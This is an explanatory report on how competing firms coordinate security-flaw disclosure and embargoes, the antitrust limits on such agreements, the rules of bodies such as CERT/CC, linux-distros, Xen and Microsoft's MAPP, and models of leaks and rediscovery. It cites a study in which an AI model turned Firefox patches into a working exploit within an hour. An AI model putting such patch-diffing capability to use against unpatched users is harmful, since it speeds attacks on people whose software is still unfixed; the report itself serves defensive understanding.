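# How competing firms fix security flaws together, and where antitrust law sets the limits

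## Why rivals sometimes have to fix a flaw together

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, and telling the public once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The simplest case involves only the researcher who found the flaw and the company that makes the product. But companies build their products out of shared parts (free software libraries, network protocols, processor designs), so one flaw can affect the products of many firms, some of them competitors. To protect their customers, these firms may have to share confidential details of the flaw, agree on a day to publish, and decide who else hears of it before then.

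Antitrust law, which protects competition, restricts agreements between rivals, and in the United States some of these agreements are crimes. Patching a software library together is very different from fixing prices, but it also involves a private agreement between competitors, in this case about what they will release and when. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now face this problem for two reasons. Their models can turn security flaws into working attacks, and their leaders have talked publicly about slowing AI development together.

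### Vulnerabilities, patches and embargoes

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. An *exploit* is a working attack that uses the flaw. Building an exploit usually takes more work than finding the flaw. For example, a researcher may know how to crash a program but still be far from controlling the machine it runs on. A *patch* is a code change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the people who install it.

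Most publicly recorded flaws carry a *CVE number* (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), such as CVE-2008-1447, so that a bank's security team and its suppliers can be sure they mean the same flaw. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) advises in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that vendors who ship the same unmodified code should use one number for the same flaw. Otherwise customers struggle to work out their own risk.

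The CERT Coordination Center is a long-standing US coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and vendors. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to two questions: what should I do with this information, and who else should I tell? The finder and everyone who learns of the flaw keep asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) reports that 92 percent of researchers in a US government survey used some form of coordinated disclosure, and that those who went public instead had often seen communication with the vendor break down first.

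An *embargo* is the agreed period in which only chosen parties know of a vulnerability. Firms told during the embargo are members, and the rest are non-members. The drawback is that non-members go on using or selling a flawed product without knowing it. An embargo can still be justified because, as the CERT Coordination Center argues, a warning without a fix can help attackers more than defenders. This reason is weaker once attackers already know of the flaw, and FIRST recommends an embargo only where there is no clear evidence of earlier publication or active attacks. Embargoes also need an end. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch and, if the vendor meets that deadline, allows another 30 days for users to install it.

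### Five vendors, one library

Suppose five companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, sell competing office routers. All five use the same free library in their routers to read network traffic. A researcher discovers that an oversized message makes the library write past the end of its memory, which lets an attacker take over the router. She owns an Alder router, so she tells Alder. She cannot see who else uses the library.

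Alder's engineers add a check on the length of the message and ship the patch on Tuesday. Alder has handled its own product well, but attackers can download its old and new code and compare them. The only difference is the length check, which shows them where the flaw is. The other four companies ship the same library without the check, so an attack built from Alder's patch works on their customers, and those companies do not yet know that there is anything to fix.

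Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. It used to be slow work for specialists, which gave everyone else some time to fix the flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. AI has greatly shortened that time. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview a set of recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour. A real attack also needs targets and a way to reach them, but Birch and the others should plan on having hours where they might once have had weeks.

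The remedy is for Alder to tell the other four, directly or through a coordinator, and for all five to release their patches on the same day. Alder then has to hold a finished patch until the slowest of its competitors catches up. Its own customers stay exposed for longer so that other companies' customers are exposed for less time. Alder's customers also face the risk that someone else will find the flaw independently during the wait (*rediscovery*). The hard question in any embargo is how long this trade-off remains worthwhile.

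Something close to the example happened in 2017 with KRACK, an attack on the protocol that secures Wi-Fi. The researcher who found it notified OpenBSD, a free operating system, on 15 July, with publication tentatively planned for around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, the project's leader, objected that holding back a fix for a month was very discouraging. As a compromise, the researcher let OpenBSD patch silently before the others, but later called this a bad decision because other people might have rediscovered the flaw by inspecting the patch. A mailing-list post, *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, contains this account. The researcher decided to give OpenBSD less notice in future by telling it only near the end of the embargo.

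When nobody coordinates, a shared flaw can stay open for years. FIRST cites httpoxy, a flaw in a common way of connecting web servers to programs. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody examined the rest of the affected products until 2016, after an exploit had turned up in the wild. That investigation led to 14 CVE numbers.

A same-day release does not complete the fix either. If the library's own maintainers write the patch, the five router companies are *downstream* of them, meaning that each must adopt the fix, test it and ship it to customers. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap" and argued that a vulnerability is fixed for the user only once the update is on the device.

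### Why a firm might not cooperate

According to FIRST, coordination between vendors can fail for several reasons. Engineers cost money, the affected product may be out of support, and the flaw may be a low priority for the vendor. A vendor may not know which of its competitors use the same part. It may also withhold information from its peers for "perceived competitive advantage".

Blame is another reason rivals sometimes have to fix a flaw together. A company that confirms a flaw can look careless even if its competitors have the same one, and sometimes the finder is a competitor. In July 2025 Project Zero began publicly naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but objected that Google is not neutral, because it gains whenever its findings lower confidence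 in a competitor's products. Willis defended the policy on the grounds that Project Zero publishes no technical details at that stage, and that by now nobody should find the mere existence of a vulnerability alarming. This defence addresses the concern about helping attackers better than it addresses Schneier's objection about neutrality.

Embargoes also affect how companies compete on speed. A company that patches quickly wants customers to notice, but an embargo hides its lead. The security firm grsecurity refuses to join embargoes for this reason. In a statement reproduced on the site isopenbsdsecu.re, under *Embargoes handling*, it argues that the secret delay obscures differences in response time and in the quality of each vendor's staff. The same embargo can also give its members a lead over everyone else. Unangst, a programmer, complained on the blog *flak* that Cloudflare, a large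 internet infrastructure company, advertises its advance notice of vulnerabilities, wins customers that way, and so has a stronger claim to advance notice the next time. Smaller competitors cannot match that.

### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court long ago limited it to unreasonable restraints, according to the guide to the antitrust laws from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. A court therefore has to decide whether the firms made an agreement and whether it was unreasonable.

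Competitors can make an agreement without signing anything. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors, as quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Section 1 does not cover what one firm decides alone, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *Sherman Act Section 1 Fundamentals*. Competitors also don't make an agreement merely by watching each other and ending up behaving alike. If Alder delays its patch on its own judgement, there is no agreement, but there is one if it proposes 1 March to the other four and they all write back to accept. An embargo among competitors will nearly always count as an agreement, so any lawsuit over it would depend on whether the embargo was reasonable.

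Courts have two main ways to judge whether an agreement is reasonable. One is the *per se rule*, under which they condemn certain kinds of agreement without studying the effects. The standard examples are fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up markets, and an older FTC speech also lists certain types of boycott. Once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not hear justifications for it. Deliberate and clear violations can also lead to prosecution, with fines of up to $100 million for a company (more in some cases) and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

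Courts judge everything else under the *rule of reason*, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The FTC describes a flexible test that considers what kind of agreement the firms made, what harm it could do, and whether they needed it to get the benefits they claim. Courts decide most US antitrust cases this way.

The phrase "benefits to competition" matters because a court may refuse to count other benefits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert warned that a Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, arguably bars courts from weighing public safety against a loss of competition. Firms that patch jointly have a fairly good answer. Customers care about the quality of what they buy, fixing a security flaw makes a router better, and maintaining quality is one of the stated aims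 of antitrust law. This answer gets weaker the more the benefit goes to the general public rather than to the product's buyers.

### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff enforce these laws. The Justice Department brings civil cases and is the only one of the four that can bring criminal charges. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute, which covers everything that violates the Sherman Act. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their states' own antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals can sue for three times the damage they suffered (*triple damages*) and ask for a court order to stop the conduct.

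Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. The American Antitrust Institute's *Transition Report on Competition Policy* (2008) cites the Supreme Court's explanation in *Reiter v. Sonotone* that Congress meant triple damages to encourage private suits, which supplement the government's limited resources.

An agency's approval gives companies only limited protection. Companies that want to work together can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, a written statement of whether it intends to challenge the arrangement. The letter covers only the department's own plans, so a state attorney general, a shut-out competitor or an unhappy customer can still sue. Private plaintiffs typically act for themselves or for a group they belong to, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) has observed. General guidance is even less dependable. In December 2024 the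 two federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and they began asking the public about new ones in 2026.

Private plaintiffs don't have to wait for much before suing, as a current case shows. On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made their subscriptions worth less. The complaint rests on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). These include a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company would not wait for a waiver.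 It is for the court to decide whether such remarks amount to an agreement, but the companies have to pay lawyers either way.

### Sharing, leaving out and holding back

In the router example, Alder tells Birch, Cedar and Dogwood about the flaw but not Elm, which is small and has no security team to call. The four members then promise each other that none will ship a patch before 1 March. Antitrust law treats the disclosure, the exclusion of Elm and the agreement on timing differently.

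Sharing information is the mildest form of cooperation. Birch can't learn what Alder charges from a description of a memory error. The danger is that the firms may also share details of prices, unannounced products or release plans, because competitors who know these things about each other find it easier to stop competing.

Leaving Elm out could be a *group boycott*, an agreement among firms to deny a rival something it needs to compete. Non-members complained about this kind of exclusion after the embargo on Spectre, a processor flaw that became public in 2018. Exclusion is often lawful. According to the FTC's guide to dealings among competitors, it is a problem only where the members have a significant presence in the market and outsiders find it difficult to compete without the benefit they are denied. Its example is local boards of estate agents, some of which shut certain brokers out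 of their shared property listings.

The promise to wait until 1 March is an *output restraint*, an agreement among competitors to produce or release less, or later. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. The members' best defence is that the delay protects customers because it is short, covers one patch, and ends when the slowest member is ready. That defence is harder to apply to firms that agree to delay their main products. Felstead sees a considerable risk of per se treatment if frontier labs sign a contract to pause development, but little antitrust concern if a lab pauses entirely by its own choice.

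## The bodies that coordinate, and how each chooses its members

Alder can build its coalition on existing bodies that already pass reports of flaws between rival firms, a few of which have done so for decades. These bodies differ most in whom they admit. Some share reports with anyone who can help, while others have a fixed list of members and written admission criteria. Admission rules can determine whether Elm, the small router maker that its competitors left out, learns of a flaw before attackers do.

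### CERT/CC, a coordinator without members

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, clogged thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. That team became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

CERT/CC has no members. A finder reports a flaw through a web form, and the staff forward the report to the affected vendors as soon as they can. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendors have a patch. Project Zero allows twice as long. CERT/CC (2000) announced the rule on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers discussed flaws publicly. The staff publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix needs a change to a standard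 or to the core of an operating system. A vendor can negotiate the date but can't delay publication by ignoring CERT/CC's messages, because CERT/CC generally counts a vendor's 45 days from the first attempt to contact it.

CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It opposes open-ended secrecy, arguing that researchers who see nobody handling a flaw responsibly will publish it themselves to force the vendor to act.

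During the 45 days, CERT/CC tells trusted people about the vulnerability if they can contribute to a solution. These often include vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. They also include outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure that seem to be at risk, and the center's sponsors. A foreign vendor might be wary of the sponsors because, according to *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (Menke, 2000), the Defense Department funded the center.

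CERT/CC's staff would tell Elm about the flaw, without Elm having to apply, if they realised that it ships the library and knew whom to contact. CERT/CC can decline a case if the flaw is minor or if its staff have little to add. A finder whose case is declined can go straight to the vendor, and CERT/CC lets finders publish at any time. A vendor that disputes CERT/CC's assessment can add its own statement to the public notice.

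The center was still doing this work on 16 November 2026, when it published *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (CERT/CC, 2026), a notice about archive tools, packaging systems and other programs that block writing to certain protected files. These programs compare file names byte by byte, but Apple's file system can treat "ß" and "ss" as the same letters, so an attacker can get past the check with a different spelling. The vendors had made the same mistake, and several had issued patches. A coordinator is especially useful here because the affected firms are not linked by a shared library and could not easily have identified one another.

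### The numbering system behind them all

Every body in this section relies on CVE numbers. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE programme under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Organisations outside MITRE assign most of the numbers. These *CVE Numbering Authorities* each work within an agreed scope, often their own products. CISA counted 453 of them in April 2025. A firm pays nothing to become one, but it must have a public disclosure policy. CERT/CC is also one, and it assigns the number when no affected vendor can, or when several vendors are involved and it is unclear which of them should.

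The CVE system has depended on one contract. In April 2025 MITRE warned that federal funding would lapse the next day, and CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. CISA later insisted that it had the money all along and that the problem was contract administration. In March 2026 Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that a renegotiated contract had removed the looming expiry date. Her sources said the programme now seemed to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

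CISA then turned to the quality of the records. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes a plan covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of each record. It also gives a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for 2026, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. The programme's board is also running a pilot for numbering authorities among frontier AI researchers. According to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2026), the board affirmed in August that the pilot works within the existing rules. It also asked a small group to look at scope, duplicate findings and credit.

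### FIRST and the sharing centers

FIRST, founded in 1990, is an association of security response teams from companies, governments and universities. To join, a team needs sponsorship from existing members and must pay an annual fee. Members mainly share contacts, training and methods, so a team can use FIRST to find the right person at Birch. FIRST does not run embargoes. It maintains the *Traffic Light Protocol*, a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share information, from red (only the people addressed) to clear (anyone).

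Anyone can use FIRST's guidelines for multi-party disclosure, including non-members. FIRST wrote them for flaws that could affect a wide range of vendors and technologies at once, as Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* explains. They advise firms to build relationships before they need them, keep stakeholders' exposure low, react quickly if news gets out early and use a coordinator where appropriate. The guidelines aren't binding, so if Alder ignores them and leaves Elm out, Elm cannot appeal to FIRST.

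*ISACs*, or information sharing and analysis centers, began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It told US officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to create a private center for sharing security information. The directive left the design to industry, and each sector built its own. Financial firms launched theirs in 1999. Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and other technology companies, many of them competitors, announced another in January 2001.

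ISAC members mostly exchange information about attacks, such as the internet addresses they come from, samples of malicious files and the defences that worked. US law gives such sharing some protection from antitrust claims. The information is most useful to the people who run the products. A bank that learns attackers are exploiting a router flaw can block the traffic before Alder has a patch, but the bank's ISAC does not decide when Alder releases the patch. ISACs therefore raise few of the questions about agreed release dates that an embargo raises.

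A firm's sector mostly determines whether it can join an ISAC. Each ISAC sets its own terms, and a firm it refuses has little recourse beyond the ISAC's own management. The financial sector's ISAC charges large institutions more than small ones. The Multi-State ISAC had long been free to the state and local governments it serves, but it moved to paid membership when its federal funding ended in the autumn of 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, so the number of sectors covered may grow.

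### Linux distributions: two weeks at most

A Linux distribution is an operating system assembled from thousands of free components, many of which rival distributions also ship. Red Hat, SUSE and Ubuntu's maker, for example, compete for the same business customers. Openwall, a security project, hosts a private mailing list called linux-distros, where the security teams of twenty distributions receive early notice of flaws. A wider list, distros, adds four systems outside Linux, including FreeBSD.

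Reporters use the distros list late in the process. They should first consider telling the developers of the flawed component, and for the Linux kernel they must do so and wait for the fix. When someone asked whether Akrites, a coalition launched in 2026, duplicated the list, Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites also checks and repairs flaws, while the distros list handles only the last stage, in which members package and test a finished fix. Coopersmith works on Oracle Solaris, a member of the wider list.

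The embargo can be short because the fix usually exists already. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. Every report must propose a publication date, and on the agreed date the reporter must post enough detail to Openwall's open list, oss-security, for non-members to fix the flaw too. If the fix is already in a public code repository, Openwall generally treats the flaw as public and sends the reporter to oss-security.

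Members may use what they learn only to prepare a fix for their own users and, in rare extreme cases, to protect the servers those users most depend on, as long as the change reveals as little as possible. They may not tell customers or colleagues elsewhere in the company, so Amazon's Linux team may not warn the rest of Amazon. Nor may they ship the fix early, even without explaining it. A member that leaks information must report the leak at once, investigate it and explain how it will prevent another.

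Members must contribute work. Openwall publishes a list of the jobs, with a lead and a backup for each. Red Hat develops fixes, Ubuntu tests patches, Amazon watches public channels for leaks, and Oracle checks whether each new report is complete. Several backup positions are vacant.

A distribution must meet nine criteria to join. These include having users outside its own organisation, taking part in public security discussions and showing at least a year of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. The ten-day test exists because a distribution that takes months to patch would gain little from a week's notice. It also lets an outsider qualify on the fixes it has released without early notice. A distribution that only rebuilds another's work has to explain why advance notice would help it release sooner. Such distributions can still join, and AlmaLinux and a Rocky Linux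 team, whose systems both derive from Red Hat's, are members.

An applicant also needs someone to vouch for it. Openwall accepts a voucher from a member or from an unaffiliated person who has been active on the public oss-security list for years, so members can't keep a competitor out just by staying silent. Applicants make their case on oss-security, where anyone can read the discussion and join in. In April 2014 linux-distros admitted Amazon and turned down Qlustar, another distribution. Roland (2014), in *Request for linux-distros list membership*, replied for Qlustar that the reasoning was fair and that it might reapply when it met more of the criteria. This is only one case, but it shows that the closest thing linux-distros has to an appeal is arguing in public and applying again.

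### Xen's pre-disclosure list

Xen is free software that lets one physical server run many separate virtual machines. Hosting companies rent these machines to unrelated customers, so a flaw that breaks the separation between machines can expose one customer to another. The project keeps a *pre-disclosure list* of organisations that receive its security notices and patches early. Under its *Security policy*, the project aims to take one working week to prepare a notice and then give the list two more working weeks before publication.

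Four groups can join: public hosting providers, vendors of systems built on Xen, distributors of operating systems that support Xen, and organisations that run roughly 300,000 or more Xen virtual machines for their own use. Hosts, vendors and distributors need only offer a genuine service. A company's service is genuine if people pay for it. A volunteer project probably qualifies if two or three developers each work on it three or four hours a week, but probably not if one person spends a few hours a month on it.

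The Xen Project's first list, in 2012, was for large-scale hosts and widely deployed products. Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* records a later unanimous vote to open it to hosts, vendors and distributors of any size. The project's change log shows that 27 organisations joined between 26 September and 1 October 2014, during the embargo on a flaw known as XSA-108. They included Alibaba, Namecheap and many small hosts. Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014) says that the security team faced difficult questions of interpretation during those days and had to formalise its handling of applications in a hurry.

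The project rewrote the application process a few months later. Applicants now write to a public mailing list with links to web pages that show they use Xen and explain how outsiders can report flaws to them. The security team posts its decision on the list and may not accept an incomplete application. An applicant that disagrees can appeal through the project's ordinary governance.

In 2021 France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, asked to join the list as a body that warns others about vulnerabilities, which matched none of the four groups. Jackson (2021), in *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list*, refused on behalf of the security team because it could not waive the policy. He added that ANSSI could not have passed the warnings on anyway, except to organisations already on the list. Some of the organisations it warns might qualify in their own right, and ANSSI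 could publicly propose a change of policy. Applying the rules without discretion protects small applicants from favouritism, but it also kept out a government agency that was not a competitor.

Xen Project allows its members more than Openwall does. Members can share fixes and analysis with each other's security teams. They can also install the fix on their own servers during the embargo if the project gives permission, which it normally does. A member host's customers may therefore already be protected when the flaw is published, while non-members are only starting to patch. Hosting companies compete partly on security, so Xen membership has a commercial value that linux-distros membership largely lacks.

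Members also have an interest in when the embargo ends. In 2012 a list member lobbied successfully for a longer one, according to *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, an account from the project's mailing list. Under the project's current policy, which dates from January 2026, Xen's security team takes over decisions about late changes to the date from the person who found the flaw once a notice goes to the list. This spares a lone researcher from pressure by large companies.

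Other projects strike the balance differently. OpenSearch's *Documenting our security issue response process* (2022) calls a pre-disclosure list "a risk balancing act", because too many recipients make a leak more likely and too few leave most users rushing to respond. Xen publishes the names of its members, which lets outsiders check for favouritism. LF Decentralized Trust, a Linux Foundation umbrella for blockchain and related projects, recommends keeping the list private so that attackers can't use it to find targets. A project's security team admits members by majority vote, and a firm that feels unfairly treated can complain to the umbrella's technical advisory body.

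### MAPP, a programme run by one vendor

Security companies sell filters that block attacks on computers that have not yet been patched. To write a filter, they need to know what the attack looks like. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which Microsoft started in 2008, gives its members technical details of security flaws shortly before the patches come out. Microsoft chooses the members, binds them by contract and can remove them. It also sells security software, so it decides how much notice some of its competitors get.

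MAPP's first known leak came in 2012. On 13 March Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Two days later it found public code that could crash unpatched machines. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what it had given MAPP members. Burt (2012) reported on 3 May, in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*, that Microsoft's investigation had traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, and that the code had reached a Chinese-language forum. Microsoft expelled the firm for breaching its non-disclosure agreement but declined to be more specific, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft partnership gives the boot to Chinese security firm*. Since the patch was already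 out, the leak mainly saved attackers the work of comparing old and new code.

In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before it released patches, so suspicion fell on those who had advance notice. Bloomberg's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft’s Cyber Overhaul* (2025) reported that on 22 July Microsoft accused three Chinese hacking groups, two of them tied to the government. Microsoft also investigated whether a MAPP leak had led to the attacks. The evidence of a leak was weaker than in 2012, when Microsoft had traced one to a named company.

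Microsoft nevertheless changed the rules that month. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes Microsoft spokesperson David Cuddy as saying that the limits apply in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments". Since 2021, China has required product makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days of learning of them. About a dozen Chinese companies were members. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they now get "a more general written description" instead of sample attack code, and only when the patches come out.

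The 2012 expulsion punished one firm for its own breach, while the 2025 limits apply to every member in the affected countries, including those that never leaked anything. Microsoft's reasoning is easy to follow, because a contract cannot stop a firm from obeying its own government. But the limits also affect those firms' customers, who now wait longer for their filters, and a firm can regain its former access only by moving to an unaffected country.

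### The rules side by side

When a body's members compete with its applicants, published criteria and public decisions are the best evidence that it chooses members for their ability to protect users. Openwall and Xen offer both, but a firm that Microsoft turns away can ask only Microsoft about the decision.

| Body | What it shares | Who admits | Cost to members | Permitted use | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
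| CERT/CC | Unpublished flaws | No membership; staff choose whom to tell | None | Preparing a fix | Finder may publish; vendor may add a statement |
| FIRST | Contacts, methods, guidelines | Existing members sponsor a team | Annual fee | As the Traffic Light label allows | Guidelines stay open to all |
| ISACs | News of attacks and defences | Each center, by sector | Often a fee scaled to size | Defending own systems | The center's own management |
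| Openwall's linux-distros | Flaws, up to 14 days early | List operator, after public discussion | Assigned work | Fixing own distribution | Argue in public, reapply |
| Xen Project's list | Notices and patches, about two working weeks early | Project security team, by fixed criteria | No fee; public evidence of eligibility | Preparing fixes; installing them early with permission | Appeal through project governance |
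| Microsoft's MAPP | Details for writing filters | Microsoft | A contract and continuing review | Protecting customers | Ask Microsoft |

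## Embargoes, and the test of Spectre and Meltdown

Openwall and Xen Project keep their embargoes to about two weeks, but the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that became public in January 2018, lasted seven months. It included direct competitors, left out many smaller firms, and ended six days early. Two committees of the US Congress then made the companies explain themselves in writing, so the record is unusually detailed.

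### The odds of keeping a secret

An embargo fails if a member leaks the flaw or an outsider finds it. Suppose an embargo has n members, each with a small chance l of leaking in any given week, and outsiders have a chance r of rediscovering the flaw in any given week. The weekly chance of failure is about n·l + r. The embargo has to survive each of its T weeks, so the weekly chances of survival multiply, and the probability that it holds to the end is approximately

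exp(−(n·l + r)·T)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten members each have a 0.2% chance of leaking per week, outsiders have a 0.3% chance of rediscovery per week, and the embargo lasts 30 weeks. The weekly chance of failure is 10 × 0.2% + 0.3% = 2.3%, which gives the embargo about a 50% chance of holding. With forty members, the weekly chance of failure rises to 8.3%, and the embargo has only about an 8% chance of holding. The same invented rates give these chances for other lengths:

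| Length of embargo | 1 member | 10 members | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 99% | 96% | 85% |
| 13 weeks | 94% | 74% | 34% |
| 30 weeks | 86% | 50% | 8% |

Forty members can keep a secret for two weeks about as reliably as one member can keep it for thirty weeks. This helps explain how Openwall can share flaws with two dozen operating system teams, some of them small, without constant leaks.

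The formula also gives a rough test for admitting one more member, if we assume that an embargo that fails early protects nobody. In a 30-week embargo, an extra member with a 0.2 percent weekly chance of leaking cuts the odds of success by about 6 percent, so admitting it is worthwhile only if it increases the number of users the embargo protects by more than about 6 percent. In a two-week embargo, the threshold is 0.4 percent. A small hosting company could easily meet the two-week threshold but would almost never meet the 30-week one. The real thresholds are lower, because a patch that is nearly ready when the news gets out still helps.

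The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Members are not equally trustworthy, and one careless firm with a 2% weekly chance of leaking adds as much risk as ten ordinary ones. They also protect very different numbers of users, so a list of ten could cover most of the world's computers or hardly any. An embargo's length also depends on its members, since everyone waits for the slowest firm. Finally, the model assumes that outsiders can't see the work of fixing a flaw, but that work was visible with Spectre and Meltdown.

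### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery, mainly to inform a dispute about governments, which sometimes keep flaws secret to use for spying. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

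The lower estimate came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group had developed between 2002 and 2016. Over the whole 14 years, other people found and published the flaws behind about 40 percent of them. An organisation with a stockpile would regularly discard flaws that had become public, so the researchers also calculated the share that became public over shorter periods. The median was 5.76 percent for a year and 0.87 percent for 90 days.

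They also fitted a curve to 127 exploits with usable dates, assuming a constant risk of discovery as the embargo model does, and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. That implies a risk of about 0.28% a week, close to the invented 0.3% above. The yearly median of 5.76% implies a lower risk, about 0.11% a week. The two figures differ partly because the survival estimate leaves out exploits whose status was uncertain and flaws that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

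In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris found more rediscovery. They used the records of four software projects and counted a flaw as rediscovered if two independent parties had reported it. They looked only at flaws of high or critical severity, except at OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Share |
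|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures revise the ones Schneier (2017) gave in July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year. The team later removed many of the Chrome duplicates after finding that they came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. The remaining records have gaps. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

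Herr and colleagues found that second finders had reported 9.5 percent of Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of Android flaws within three months, while RAND's rate over 90 days was 0.87 percent. They attributed most of the gap to differences in the data, since RAND's flaws came from a group that picks flaws for use in operations, while bug reports cover flaws of every kind. They also objected that RAND's data set was small and secret, which makes the result hard to check. Ablon and Bogart offered a similar explanation for their low rate, suggesting that private exploit developers may look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different techniques. Some people in the exploit trade thought RAND's lifetimes were too long. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that the average shelf life he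 saw was closer to one year.

Bug reports are probably the better guide for embargoes, since most embargoed flaws come from people who report them. But everyone Herr and colleagues counted had told the vendor, and a second finder who does that can join the embargo. Criminals and spies who find the same flaw don't report it, so the figures show how easily others can find a flaw but not how often criminals and spies do.

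More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so the weekly risk is highest at the start. If the model's ten members try to keep a secret for four weeks, the embargo has about a 92 percent chance of holding with RAND's yearly rediscovery rate, and about 79 percent with the Android rate for the first month. Over 30 weeks the gap is a little smaller, 53 percent against 43, because most of the risk by then comes from the members. All these figures date from before AI systems began finding flaws in bulk.

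### What the flaws let an attacker do

A processor works much faster than a computer's main memory. To avoid waiting, it guesses what a program will do next and starts on that work early, which engineers call *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but Horn (2018), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, showed that some traces of the work remain.

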